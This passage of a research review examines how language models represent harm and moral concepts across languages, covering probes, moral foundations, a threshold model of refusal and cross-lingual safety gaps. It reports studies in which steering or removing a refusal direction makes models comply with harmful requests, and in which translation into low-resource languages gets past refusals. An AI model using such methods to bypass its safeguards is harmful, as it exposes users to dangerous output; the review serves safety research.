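| Truthfulness | 84.1% | 85.0% | 78.9% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Toxicity | 91.8% | 87.1% | 75.0% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
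| Harmfulness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.3% |

Of the four moral concepts, commonsense morality and deontology are about as readable as toxicity in English and Spanish, while utilitarianism and fairness are hard to read even in English. In Finnish, three of the four score close to chance. Their true scores may be even closer, because Xu and colleagues report the best layer for each result, and picking the best of many layers raises a score slightly even when no layer encodes the concept.

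Harmfulness, by contrast, remains readable in almost every language. Llama-2-70B reached 99.0 percent for harmfulness in Swahili, which isn't among its listed training languages, compared with 82.3 percent for toxicity, 71.6 for deontology, 60.5 for fairness and 57.9 for utilitarianism.

A model that hardly knows Finnish can't understand most harmful requests in it, so something simpler than harmfulness must help to separate them from the harmless ones. The results therefore don't show that harm is the most universal of these concepts. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones are unrelated everyday instructions, so the two texts in a pair can differ in topic, length and form. In the published example, the harmless text is a question about customer segments, and the harmful one is a command to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Words such as "script"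 may also look similar in many languages. In the commonsense morality pairs, by contrast, the two texts are often identical except for a word or two, so the model has to understand those words.

Balani and Panda found the same effect within a single concept. Harm became much less readable in Amharic and Swahili when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. The gap between harmfulness and morality in Xu and colleagues' results may therefore come mostly from how the datasets pair their texts. Testing this would require text pairs that are equally similar for every concept.

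### Which languages resemble each other

Xu and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept in different languages. In the three models with about 7 billion parameters, English and French vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.92 to 0.95. Vectors for different concepts had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.54 across the two languages, and about the same within English. A similarity of 0.5 between two languages would therefore not be evidence that they share a particular moral concept. All seven vectors point from something bad to something good, which may be why vectors for different concepts are so similar.

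Which languages had similar vectors depended on the model's training data. In BLOOMZ, the vectors were similar among the better-represented languages, except Spanish, and least similar for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up at most half a percent of the training text. In Llama-2, the vectors for the other languages resembled each other more than they resembled the English vectors.

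The Llama-2 result is surprising if the model works through English, because every language should then be closest to English. But the result may come from translation. Google Translate produced every text except the English originals, and any patterns common to all its output languages would make those languages look alike. Xu and colleagues argue that translated text should, if anything, be closer to English, which would make the gap they found more convincing. Without texts originally written in the other languages, it's impossible to know which effect is stronger.

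Related languages had more similar vectors. In BLOOMZ, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same family, were very similar to each other, although neither was close to most other languages. Swahili and Chichewa were also very similar to each other. Over all language pairs in Llama-2-7B, similarity between vectors had almost no correlation with how closely the languages are related (−0.04). The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers computed it separately for pairs with and without English and averaged the two. One of those groups contains only 11 pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, related languages would not be expected to have more similar vectors in a completely language-neutral space. The similarity could reflect a moral concept that the two languages share, or just similar grammar and vocabulary.

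### Transfer from high-resource languages

A vector from one language may also classify pairs in another. Xu and colleagues used a demanding standard, counting transfer from French to Swahili as successful only if the French vector classified Swahili pairs at least as well as the Swahili vector did. If the Swahili vector reached 80 percent accuracy and the French vector 79, they would count the transfer as a failure, even though the two languages would clearly share much of the representation.

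By this standard, transfer in Llama-2 and Qwen mostly ran one way, from the dominant languages to the others. In Llama-2-7B, transfer succeeded in about 55 percent of cases when concept recognition was at least as good in the source language as in the target language, and in 6 percent when it was worse. For the largest BLOOMZ model, the figures were 68 and 33 percent.

The contrast is clearest for English. The researchers compared eight languages found in the training data of both Llama-2 and BLOOMZ. In Llama-2-7B, no vector from the other seven languages worked as well in English as the English vector, but in the largest BLOOMZ model all seven did. The special role of English in transfer therefore seems to depend on the training data, as does its role in the words decoded from middle layers.

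As with Schut and colleagues' topic vectors, one-way transfer could reflect either an English-centred space or more accurate English vectors. Each language had the same number of training pairs, so a shortage of examples can't have made the other vectors less accurate, but poor translations or the model's weak ability in a language could have. The Llama-2 results suggest that the English vectors were more accurate, because they transferred best despite being less similar to the others.

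The study's causal evidence covers only harmfulness. Xu and colleagues steered the three Llama-2 models to comply with 103 harmful instructions in 12 languages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average compliance outside English rose from 6 percent to 94 percent with the English vector and to 97 percent with each language's own vector. The English vector was at a slight disadvantage because the researchers tuned steering strength and layers for each language's own vector but reused the English settings when applying the English vector to other languages.

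They conclude that value alignment can be controlled across languages. Their experiment supports this for refusal, and Wang and colleagues later found the same with newer models and more languages. But the original experiment didn't include steering with the vectors for commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism or fairness. It remains unknown whether an English vector for any of these would change a model's moral judgments in Chinese.

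### Moral foundations

The newer studies use a different list of concepts. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, holds that people everywhere share several kinds of moral intuition but give them different weight. The usual list has five:

- Care: concern about suffering and cruelty.
- Fairness: concern about cheating and unequal treatment.
- Loyalty: concern about betraying one's family, group or country.
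- Authority: concern about disobedience and disrespect for tradition.
- Sanctity: concern about degrading things that people regard as pure or sacred.

Some versions of the theory add liberty, which concerns oppression, or split fairness into equality and proportionality. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. Most people endorse care and fairness strongly. Support for the binding foundations varies more and tends to be higher among religious people, conservatives and members of collectivist cultures.

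A rival view in psychology holds that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. If a model worked that way, its direction for disloyalty would be little more than a direction for harm.

Moral foundations theory is useful for comparing languages because it predicts where they should differ. A model that has learned the views of several communities might treat cruelty the same way in all their languages but obedience differently. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that models' scores on the foundations vary with the language of the prompt, and Farid and colleagues found that models' verdicts do too. Neither result shows whether the directions for moral concepts differ between languages.

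### Five foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It tested two versions of each model: the base version, trained only to predict text, and the version its developers had further trained to follow instructions.

The directions were computed from 1,325 one-sentence scenarios, about 200 for each moral foundation and another 200 in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. Another language model wrote many of the scenarios, and human experts checked them. The social-convention scenarios are a useful control because a direction computed against them shouldn't just represent that someone did something odd.

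Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. This is a harder test than Xu and colleagues', whose new pairs came from the same datasets as those used to produce the vectors. All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, with moral posts separated from the social-norms baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

These effects are modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. If the scores form two bell curves of equal spread, a separation of 0.71 gives an AUC of about 0.69. Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction did better even in most low-resource languages, though on much easier prompts. The result shows that a moral direction from one kind of English text works only moderately well on another. A low figure doesn't mean that the models lack the concept, because Reddit posts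 are messy and people often disagree about which foundation a post expresses.

The directions already existed in the base models, and instruction training changed them. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts, which should score above the baseline, scored below it in 33 percent of layers before instruction training and 4 percent after. If developers do most of this training in English, it could change English moral directions more than those in other languages, but the study doesn't compare languages.

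To test whether the models use the directions, the researchers steered the models during a moral questionnaire that rates agreement from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along a foundation's direction raised or lowered that foundation's score in proportion to the strength of steering. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology, in line with the known link between the binding foundations and conservatism.

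These results go well beyond decoding. But a model might agree more strongly with general statements about authority without judging a particular act of disobedience more harshly.

Yu and colleagues also split the directions into features with sparse autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, care contained separate groups of features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction usually had a larger effect than steering with the full direction. Comparing languages by a single cosine similarity for "care" could hide which features they share. For example, two languages could share a feature for physical suffering but differ in the other features that make up care.

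### How the foundations relate to each other

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether the moral foundations are separate or are versions of one "this is moral" direction. The study covers six foundations, including liberty, in three small base models from the OLMo family with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on 32 pairs of English sentences, each pair containing a moral sentence and a similar neutral one, and compared the probes' directions.

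In the 1-billion-parameter model, the directions for the moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 at a middle layer, so the foundations are mostly distinct but have something in common. To check that this similarity doesn't arise whenever striking text is compared with neutral text, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral contrasts, such as past versus present tense and formal versus informal style. Their average similarity was 0.01. The common part of the moral directions might still reflect emotional charge instead of morality, which Reblitz-Richardson names as an open question.

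In another control, the six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences as their contrast. Their average similarity rose from 0.01 to 0.53, even though the concepts had not changed, because the directions all pointed away from those sentences. The method of finding directions also mattered. In the first layer, the moral directions had an average similarity of 0.22 when they came from probes and 0.41 when they came from differences in means. Comparisons between languages need to account for both effects, especially since most of them rely on differences in means.

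The directions didn't group into individualizing and binding foundations. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance. Care and sanctity clustered together more often than any other pair, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable.

Reblitz-Richardson also removed or added the directions while the larger of the two standard models generated text, and each direction mostly affected its own foundation. Reblitz-Richardson treats these results as preliminary because the tests included no comparison with random directions and the largest effects required unnaturally strong steering. The paper describes no tests in languages other than English.

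Its results on different styles of text are nevertheless relevant to languages. Probes trained on plain statements classified short narratives about moral dilemmas poorly, and those for authority and loyalty were close to chance. But the directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in over 95 percent of pairs for every foundation, so only the cut-off had moved. A change of style within English can therefore cause a failure that could be mistaken for a missing concept. Aziz and colleagues also found that the direction held and the cut-off moved for harm in low-resource languages.

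### Shared items can look like shared concepts

Xu and colleagues translated the same English items into every language, which can make a model's concepts look more alike across languages than they are. Suppose a model represents two facts about a story the same way in every language, with one number for whether someone disobeys an elder and another for whether they embarrass their family in public. If English speakers condemn only the disobedience, the stories they label wrong might differ from those they label acceptable by an average of 4 on the first number and 0 on the second, which gives the vector (4, 0).

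Translating these stories leaves their content and labels unchanged, so the vector in the second language is again (4, 0). Its cosine similarity with the English vector is 1. But speakers of that language may care about both facts, and more about the embarrassment. Stories they wrote and labelled themselves might give (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the English vector.

The translated items show that the model represents English speakers' distinctions in the second language, but they can't show whether it also represents the distinctions made by the community that speaks that language. This is less of a problem for refusal, since people mostly agree about which requests are dangerous. When Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite harmful questions in local phrasing, the directions hardly changed. Rewriting moral stories for another community, however, could change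 which ones depict wrongdoing.

The choice of items appears to matter a great deal. Reblitz-Richardson computed the foundation directions a second time, using 30 published English scenarios instead of the study's own sentences. The two directions for the same foundation, in the same model and language, had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. In Xu and colleagues' study, English and French vectors from the same items had a similarity of at least 0.92. The two studies used different models and concepts, and an average over five scenarios per foundation is very noisy, so better data would narrow the gap. Even so, the high similarity between languages may be due as much to the repeated items as to a shared concept.

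### Does moral content survive translation?

Translation could also make languages look less alike by garbling the moral content. Skórski (2026) tested this for Polish in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*. He had a Claude model translate about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. He then used LaBSE, a separate encoder that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and trained simple classifiers on those vectors to detect each foundation in the English and Polish versions. The table gives each classifier's AUC.

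| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, English | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.766 |
| Reddit, Polish | 0.843 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| Twitter, English | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| Twitter, Polish | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The losses are at most 0.02 in these combined figures, but some individual topics lost more, up to 0.047 for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". The translations were also imperfect. In one post, a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone became noticeably cruder in Polish, which could affect how a reader or a model judges the narrator.

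Authority lost the most in both collections. Skórski attributes this to real differences in how Polish speakers express authority. His data can't favor that explanation over simpler ones, because the Polish posts are translations of English ones and keep their English labels. A translation that blurred the wording, or an encoder that works less well in Polish, would produce the same gap. He suggests having native speakers who know the theory relabel a sample of the posts, which would test his explanation directly.

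These results make it less likely that translation destroys the moral content needed to compare moral directions, at least between English and a well-resourced European language and with a strong translator. The risk is much greater for languages as poorly resourced as Chichewa, for which Xu and colleagues used Google Translate. Even a faithful translation does not solve the problem of repeated items. If the Polish posts preserve what English-speaking annotators saw in the originals, they still record English speakers' moral judgments.

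To separate the two effects, researchers would need one set of moral stories written and labelled by Polish speakers and another by English speakers, with each set translated into the other language. They could then compute a direction for each set in each language, using the same model. Comparing directions from the same stories in the two languages would show how much the language matters. Comparing directions from the two sets in a single language would show how much the communities' judgments matter, provided that the sets covered the same topics in a similar style. Steering with each direction while the model judged new Polish stories would show which community's distinctions it uses in Polish.

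## What shared representations predict about behaviour

A model that uses the same direction for harm in English and in Thai won't necessarily refuse the same requests in both. Wang and colleagues found that models with a shared refusal direction refused at very different rates across languages. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen and which measurements would reveal the cause.

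### A threshold model of refusal

Suppose that every request gets a score along one harmfulness direction, which all languages share, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above 2. Within each group of requests, the scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. A group with an average score of $\mu$ then has the refusal rate

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi(\mu - 2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones 0, so the model refuses 97.7 percent of the harmful requests and 2.3 percent of the harmless ones.

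In a second language, harmful requests average 1.8 and harmless ones −0.2. The AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92, so a probe still separates the two groups well. But the average harmful request now falls just short of the threshold, and the model refuses only 42 percent of them.

Two things have changed in the second language. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 4 to 2, and the scores have moved down relative to the threshold. Lowering the threshold corrects only the second problem:

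| | AUC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold at 2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Second language, threshold at 2 | 0.92 | 42.1% | 1.4% |
| Second language, threshold at 0.8 | 0.92 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Second language, threshold at −0.2 | 0.92 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

To refuse as many harmful requests as in English, the model would have to refuse half of the harmless ones. If the gap between the two groups had stayed at 4 and both had moved down by 2.2, the model would still have refused 42 percent of harmful requests, but a lower threshold would have restored the English rates exactly. The refusal rate for harmful requests therefore doesn't show whether lowering the threshold would restore the English rates or make the model refuse many harmless requests.

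The two refusal rates together can, as long as the bell curves are a fair approximation. Writing $H$ for the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ for the share of harmless ones, the gap in units of spread is

$$\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

This gives 2 − (−2) = 4 for English and −0.2 − (−2.2) = 2 for the second language, without access to the activations.

Real models can refuse either less or more often in other languages than in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. One model refused 94 percent of harmful requests in English but 74 percent in Turkish, which corresponds to a drop of 0.9 spreads in the average score. The other model's refusals of unsafe requests hardly changed, but its false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6.4 percent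 in English to between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages, a rise of 0.4 to 0.8 spreads.

The second model looks more cautious outside English, possibly just because it is worse at telling the groups apart. If all its scores had moved up, refusals of unsafe requests should have risen too, unless they were already near the maximum. Both models answered in the language of the prompt at least 94.6 percent of the time, so a switch to English can't explain much of either change.

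### The same shift in a moral judgment

A shift of the same kind can make a model's moral verdicts inconsistent even if it ranks all the cases identically. Suppose a model scores dilemmas for wrongness, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and the model condemns an act when its score is above 0. Asking in another language adds 0.5 to every score. The dilemmas that scored between −0.5 and 0 now count as wrong, and their share is

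$$\Phi(0.5) - \Phi(0) = 0.69 - 0.50 = 0.19$$

So 19 percent of the verdicts flip, all from "permissible" to "wrong". The scores in the two languages are still perfectly correlated, and a direction computed from either would order the dilemmas the same way.

The number of flips depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose. If the permissible acts in a test were plainly permissible, with an average score of −3, the same shift would flip only about half a percent of them. The same model could therefore appear to judge alike in every language when tested on obvious cases, but differently across languages when tested on hard dilemmas.

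### Four ways to lose consistency

A lower threshold, better recognition and more training in the target language are different remedies, so it matters which failure a model has. At least four can occur when a concept's direction is shared:

| Failure | What happens | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak recognition | The two groups lie closer together relative to their spread | The gap along the shared direction divided by the spread, on closely matched prompts |
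| Shifted scores | Both groups move by the same amount | The average scores of both groups compared with those in English, with an unchanged AUC |
| Different weights | The concepts have the same scores, but count differently towards the answer | The effect on the answer of changing one concept by the same amount in each language |
| Language-specific execution | Equal scores lead to different answers | Refusal rates for prompts in different languages with matching scores |

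The retained component that Oppong and colleagues use is a good start for measuring weak recognition, but it leaves out the spread within each group. In the threshold example, the second language retains 50 percent of the English gap. If its spread had also been half as large, the two groups would have been as easy to separate as in English, and lowering the threshold would have fully fixed the problem. Without that change, the model would have refused only 34 percent of harmful requests, fewer than with the larger spread, because more of them would have clustered just below the threshold.

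Shifted scores are easy to confuse with weak recognition because most studies report only how the scores of harmful prompts change. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, but distinguishing the two explanations also requires the average score of harmless prompts.

Different weights matter most for moral judgment. In the earlier example about disobedience and public embarrassment, English speakers' weights and another community's had a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose that a model represents both facts identically in the two languages but uses those weights for its verdicts. If the two facts vary independently and by equal amounts across stories, and the cut-off is at the average, the share of verdicts that differ is

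$$\frac{\arccos(0.6)}{\pi} = 0.30$$

About half of these flips go in each direction, whereas a shift produces flips in only one. Changing the cut-off cannot correct them, and if the weights match what the two communities believe, it is unclear whether they should be corrected.

Kompella and Mahajan propose that execution is language-specific in Sarvam-30B, where the late layers use different experts in different languages. Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic may be a clearer case. It refused harmful requests no more often than harmless ones, although Aziz and colleagues could tell the two apart with a score computed from its activations. No threshold on that score can produce such rates. With an AUC of 0.75, for example, a threshold that refuses 5.4 percent of harmless requests, as Qwen did, would also refuse about 26 percent of harmful ones. The score therefore doesn't control refusal in Qwen's Amharic,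 unless the judge missed many refusals because the text was garbled.

A real model can have several of these failures at once. It helps to measure them in the order of the table, because matching prompts by score is meaningful only after confirming that the score tracks harm in both languages.

### The same answers from separate representations

A model can also behave similarly across languages without shared representations. It could learn to refuse separately in English and in Chinese, with perpendicular directions and no components in common, and still refuse 97.7 percent of harmful requests in each language. This requires only that the training data agree across languages, as they often will if developers translate one set of safety examples into many languages. People also write similar things about murder in most languages, so a model could learn the same moral judgement separately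 in each one.

Similar refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Slightly better evidence is whether the same harmful requests get past in both languages. If a single shared score controlled refusal, the same 2.3 percent would get past in both, whereas only about one in 1,900 would if separate mechanisms failed independently. But some requests are ambiguous or cleverly disguised, and these would get past separate mechanisms too.

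Statistics on models' answers provide limited evidence about the mechanisms that produce them. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses to MultiJail prompts from 61 configurations of commercial models. One underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in safety, which Koyejo interprets as a sign that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. The factor could equally reflect how developers train their models. A company that trains carefully against weapons requests probably trains carefully against fraud as well, so its models would do well on both even if they used a separate mechanism for each.

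An intervention in one language gives a clearer answer. Researchers could remove the English direction, or they could train a model in English to decline something arbitrary, such as questions about chess openings, and then ask it about chess openings in Thai. No developer would have included this rule in Thai safety data, so a refusal in Thai would have to come from something the languages share.

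### Adding the same vector in different languages

Steering directly tests the threshold model. Adding a fixed vector raises every score equally, so it should shift the refusal rate by the same number of standard deviations in every language, though the change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. Ivanova's figures for Qwen2.5-14B fit this prediction surprisingly well. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance by about twice as many percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but after conversion with $\Phi^{-1}$, the shifts are 1.6 standard deviations in Belarusian, 1.4 in Bashkir and 1.6 in Tajik.

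This suggests that the model responds to the added signal about as strongly in Tajik as in Belarusian, and that it complies much more in Tajik because its scores start lower. The Belarusian shift is the least certain, because compliance there fell to about 1 percent, and at that level rounding alone could move the result between 1.5 and 1.9. The figures also cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the low scores in Tajik come from weak recognition of harm or from a general lowering of scores.

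If the cause is weak recognition, restoring the English refusal rate should also produce many false refusals. In the threshold example, restoring that rate requires adding 2.2, which raises the average harmless request exactly to the threshold.

The false refusals that Faruna found in Llama-3-8B fit this, though Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had few of them. Faruna reports that MMLU scores fell by less than 0.35 points in every model, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the collapse in Llama.

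Faruna also tried steering Llama-3-8B with a single sparse-autoencoder feature instead of the full difference in means. This changed the model's output probabilities 3.5 to 7 times less and did not cause the collapse. One explanation is that the full vector contains something the single feature lacks, which triggers refusals regardless of the request. But a weaker intervention would also cause fewer false refusals, so the two methods should be compared at strengths where they restore the same number of refusals of harmful requests.

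The threshold model fails for Arabic in the same study, where no steering strength increased refusals in any of the four models. If that result holds up, even though it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings, those models don't use the English direction to refuse in Arabic.

### Latent language and consistent answers

Outside safety, researchers have tested more directly whether shared processing makes answers more consistent. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. The questions covered reading comprehension in 122 languages (Belebele), general knowledge in 15 (translated MMLU) and everyday inference in 10 (translated HellaSwag).

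For each question, they ranked the answer choices by the probability the model gave each one, and defined the consistency of two languages as the rank correlation between their rankings. This is stricter than checking whether the model picks the same answer. If a model ranks four choices 1, 2, 3, 4 in English and 1, 4, 3, 2 in Hindi, it ranks the same choice first in both, but the correlation is only 0.2.

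They also measured positive transfer, the share of questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answers correctly in another. If the model's successes in different languages were unrelated, positive transfer would equal its average accuracy. On Belebele, Qwen2.5-3B had a positive transfer of 59.9 percent and an average accuracy of 51.7 percent, a gap of only 8.2 points. On the general-knowledge questions, transfer was 66.2 percent and accuracy was 47.8 percent, a gap of 18.4 points, so more of the knowledge carried over.

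To relate this to the models' internal processing, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question with that of their English translations. They averaged

$$\log \frac{p(\text{choices in the language of the question})}{p(\text{choices in English})}$$

over questions and layers. A positive value means that the middle layers favour the question's own language. The smaller models mostly favoured English in their middle layers. In Gemma-2-27B, the question's own language overtook English from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models also leaned towards it.

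A model's answers tended to be more accurate and more consistent in languages where it favoured English. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between the log ratio and consistency was −0.4 on reading comprehension, −0.6 on general knowledge and −0.9 on everyday inference. For Qwen2.5-32B, the correlation disappeared on reading comprehension but stayed at −0.9 on everyday inference, where it covers only ten languages. Lim and colleagues conclude that models answer inconsistently because they rely on separate subspaces for individual languages instead of a shared semantic space.

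The correlations alone don't establish this. A model is likely to be more accurate in languages it knows well, and therefore more consistent, since two correct answers always agree. Knowing a language well could also affect the lens in several ways. The steering results are better evidence. For each language, the researchers took 50 questions, averaged the difference between the activations for the English versions and those for the same questions in that language, and added this vector at the end of new questions. In small models, this raised both accuracy and consistency with English, and steering the other way lowered both.

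Steering towards English had less effect in larger models. On two of the tasks, it made Qwen2.5-32B's answers more consistent with its English ones but less accurate, so greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. Steering would have this effect if the model answered some questions more accurately in the original language than in English.

The finding about size seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a larger model shared more features across languages than a smaller one. The two results may conflict only under one interpretation of the logit lens. A large model could use shared concepts throughout but begin preparing words in the output language earlier, which would raise the log ratio. But Lim and colleagues also found some signs of separation that do not depend on the logit lens. When they plotted activations for 50 parallel questions, those from Gemma-2-9B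 mostly overlapped across languages in the middle layers, while those from Gemma-2-27B overlapped only partly and then separated by language. Yoruba stayed apart from the other languages even in the smaller model.

None of these questions calls for a refusal or a moral verdict. Steering a model towards English can do little harm on factual questions if the English answer is right. Lim and colleagues caution against using the method beyond reasoning tasks because it could reinforce cultural biases. If a model judged a Chinese family dispute more consistently after such steering, it might just be giving each consideration the weight that English speakers would.

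### English-only safety training in 12 languages

If languages share a refusal mechanism, training a model to refuse harmful requests in English should also make it refuse them in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages with 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests per language. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

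They started from the two Llama models without a refusal direction so that the new training had to rebuild refusal. The table shows the percentage of test requests that got a harmful answer.

| | English | German | Polish | Slovak | Slovenian | Latvian | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | | | | | | | |
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 10.3 |
| Direction removed | 74.7 | 26.2 | 79.0 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
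| Trained in English only | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained in all 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| **Llama 70B** | | | | | | | |
| Original model | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Direction removed | 81.1 | 49.8 | 88.9 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 57.3 | 67.9 |
| Trained in English only | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Trained in all 12 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

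Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough to prevent harmful answers in other languages. The larger model's results support this, since it still gave a harmful answer to one in five Slovenian requests after English-only training. On the bell-curve scale, the training lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.3 standard deviations in Polish, 2.2 in German and 1.5 in Slovenian. English training evidently raises refusal more in some languages than in others, unlike the vector that Ivanova added.

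The smaller model showed the opposite pattern. English-only training left it safer in Slovenian and Latvian than the original Llama, and did slightly better on average than training on the balanced mixture of all 12 languages, although the paper's text states that the balanced mixture was best for both sizes. The balanced mixture also contained 12 times as many examples as the English-only data, so the comparison in the larger model cannot separate the effect of more languages from that of more data.

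Eleven further runs on the smaller model avoid this problem, because each used the same number of examples in a single language other than English. Averaged over the 12 test languages, harmful answers fell to 3.5 percent after training in French but only to 20.8 percent after training in Latvian, compared with 2.5 percent after training in English. When the model was tested in Latvian, training in English left fewer harmful answers (6.2 percent) than training in Latvian did (8.1 percent). Ivanova similarly found that the English direction worked better in Belarusian than the Belarusian one. Both results would follow if the mechanism is shared across languages and the signal is clearest in the language the model handles best.

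The language of the refusals may explain why the two model sizes differ. The larger model answered in the language of the request nearly every time. In the smaller one, English-only training reduced the share of answers in the right language by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have recognised harm in Slovenian and then refused in English, which counts as a safe answer. The larger model answered in Slovenian, so it would have needed to connect the same recognition to a Slovenian refusal. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, behaved similarly to the smaller model. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, and it gave harmful answers to at most 2 percent of requests in any of the languages.

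One weakness is that language models wrote the test requests separately in each language instead of translating them, so the Slovenian ones may be harder to refuse. Another is that RefusEU contains only harmful requests, so a model could score well by refusing too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training with templates in many languages, checks for this by measuring how often models refuse harmless requests that differ only slightly from harmful ones. In English, this rate fell from 20.8 to 6.2 percent in Apertus and hardly changed in Olmo (10.3 to 10.1) or Llama (6.4 to 5.8). It would have risen if the training had only lowered the threshold for refusing.

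Other training experiments also show that some data beyond English, or beyond the high-resource languages, is useful. When Miao and colleagues trained their safety pathways on high-resource languages alone, both models they compared were less safe on both tests than with the full mixture.

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the representations directly. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a model for giving the same prompt more nearly parallel vectors in different languages. The term can be added to safety training in a single language, so it needs little supervision in the others. They report that it improved safety across languages in several kinds of model with little loss of general ability. This supports the prediction that more sharing leads to more similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that parallel vectors are enough.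 Training could also have strengthened the harm signal in the weaker languages, which would matter more under the threshold model.

### How large the gap is in deployed models

Most of these experiments use small open models, and estimates for widely used commercial systems vary greatly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) varied the language of different parts of a harmful prompt among English, Spanish and Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, refused between 97.4 and 99.5 percent of the prompts in all nine versions. This two-point gap is negligible, but even much older models refused fairly reliably in Spanish and Chinese.

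*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) found a far larger gap for low-resource languages. The study tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests each model handled safely in English, the best model answered an average of 21.9 percent unsafely in translation, and the worst answered 44.4 percent unsafely.

This measure separates failures of translation from requests that also succeed in English, but it can detect only losses of safety. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to a random 10 percent of requests in every language, including English. The measure would show a gap of 10 percent, although the model was equally safe in every language. Migone's figures are probably too large for chance to explain fully, but their exact values depend on how the measure is calculated. Nine of the ten models changed rank when he calculated it in three different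 ways from the same answers. The differences between language families were also hard to separate from the effects of translation quality.

Koyejo counted failures in both directions and found that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The threshold model allows for this because scores can move up as well as down. A less reassuring explanation is that a model can't help with a request in Swahili that it can barely parse. Responses in low-resource languages were also more uncertain, and the requests with the largest gaps between languages tended to concern physical crimes such as theft and weapons. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

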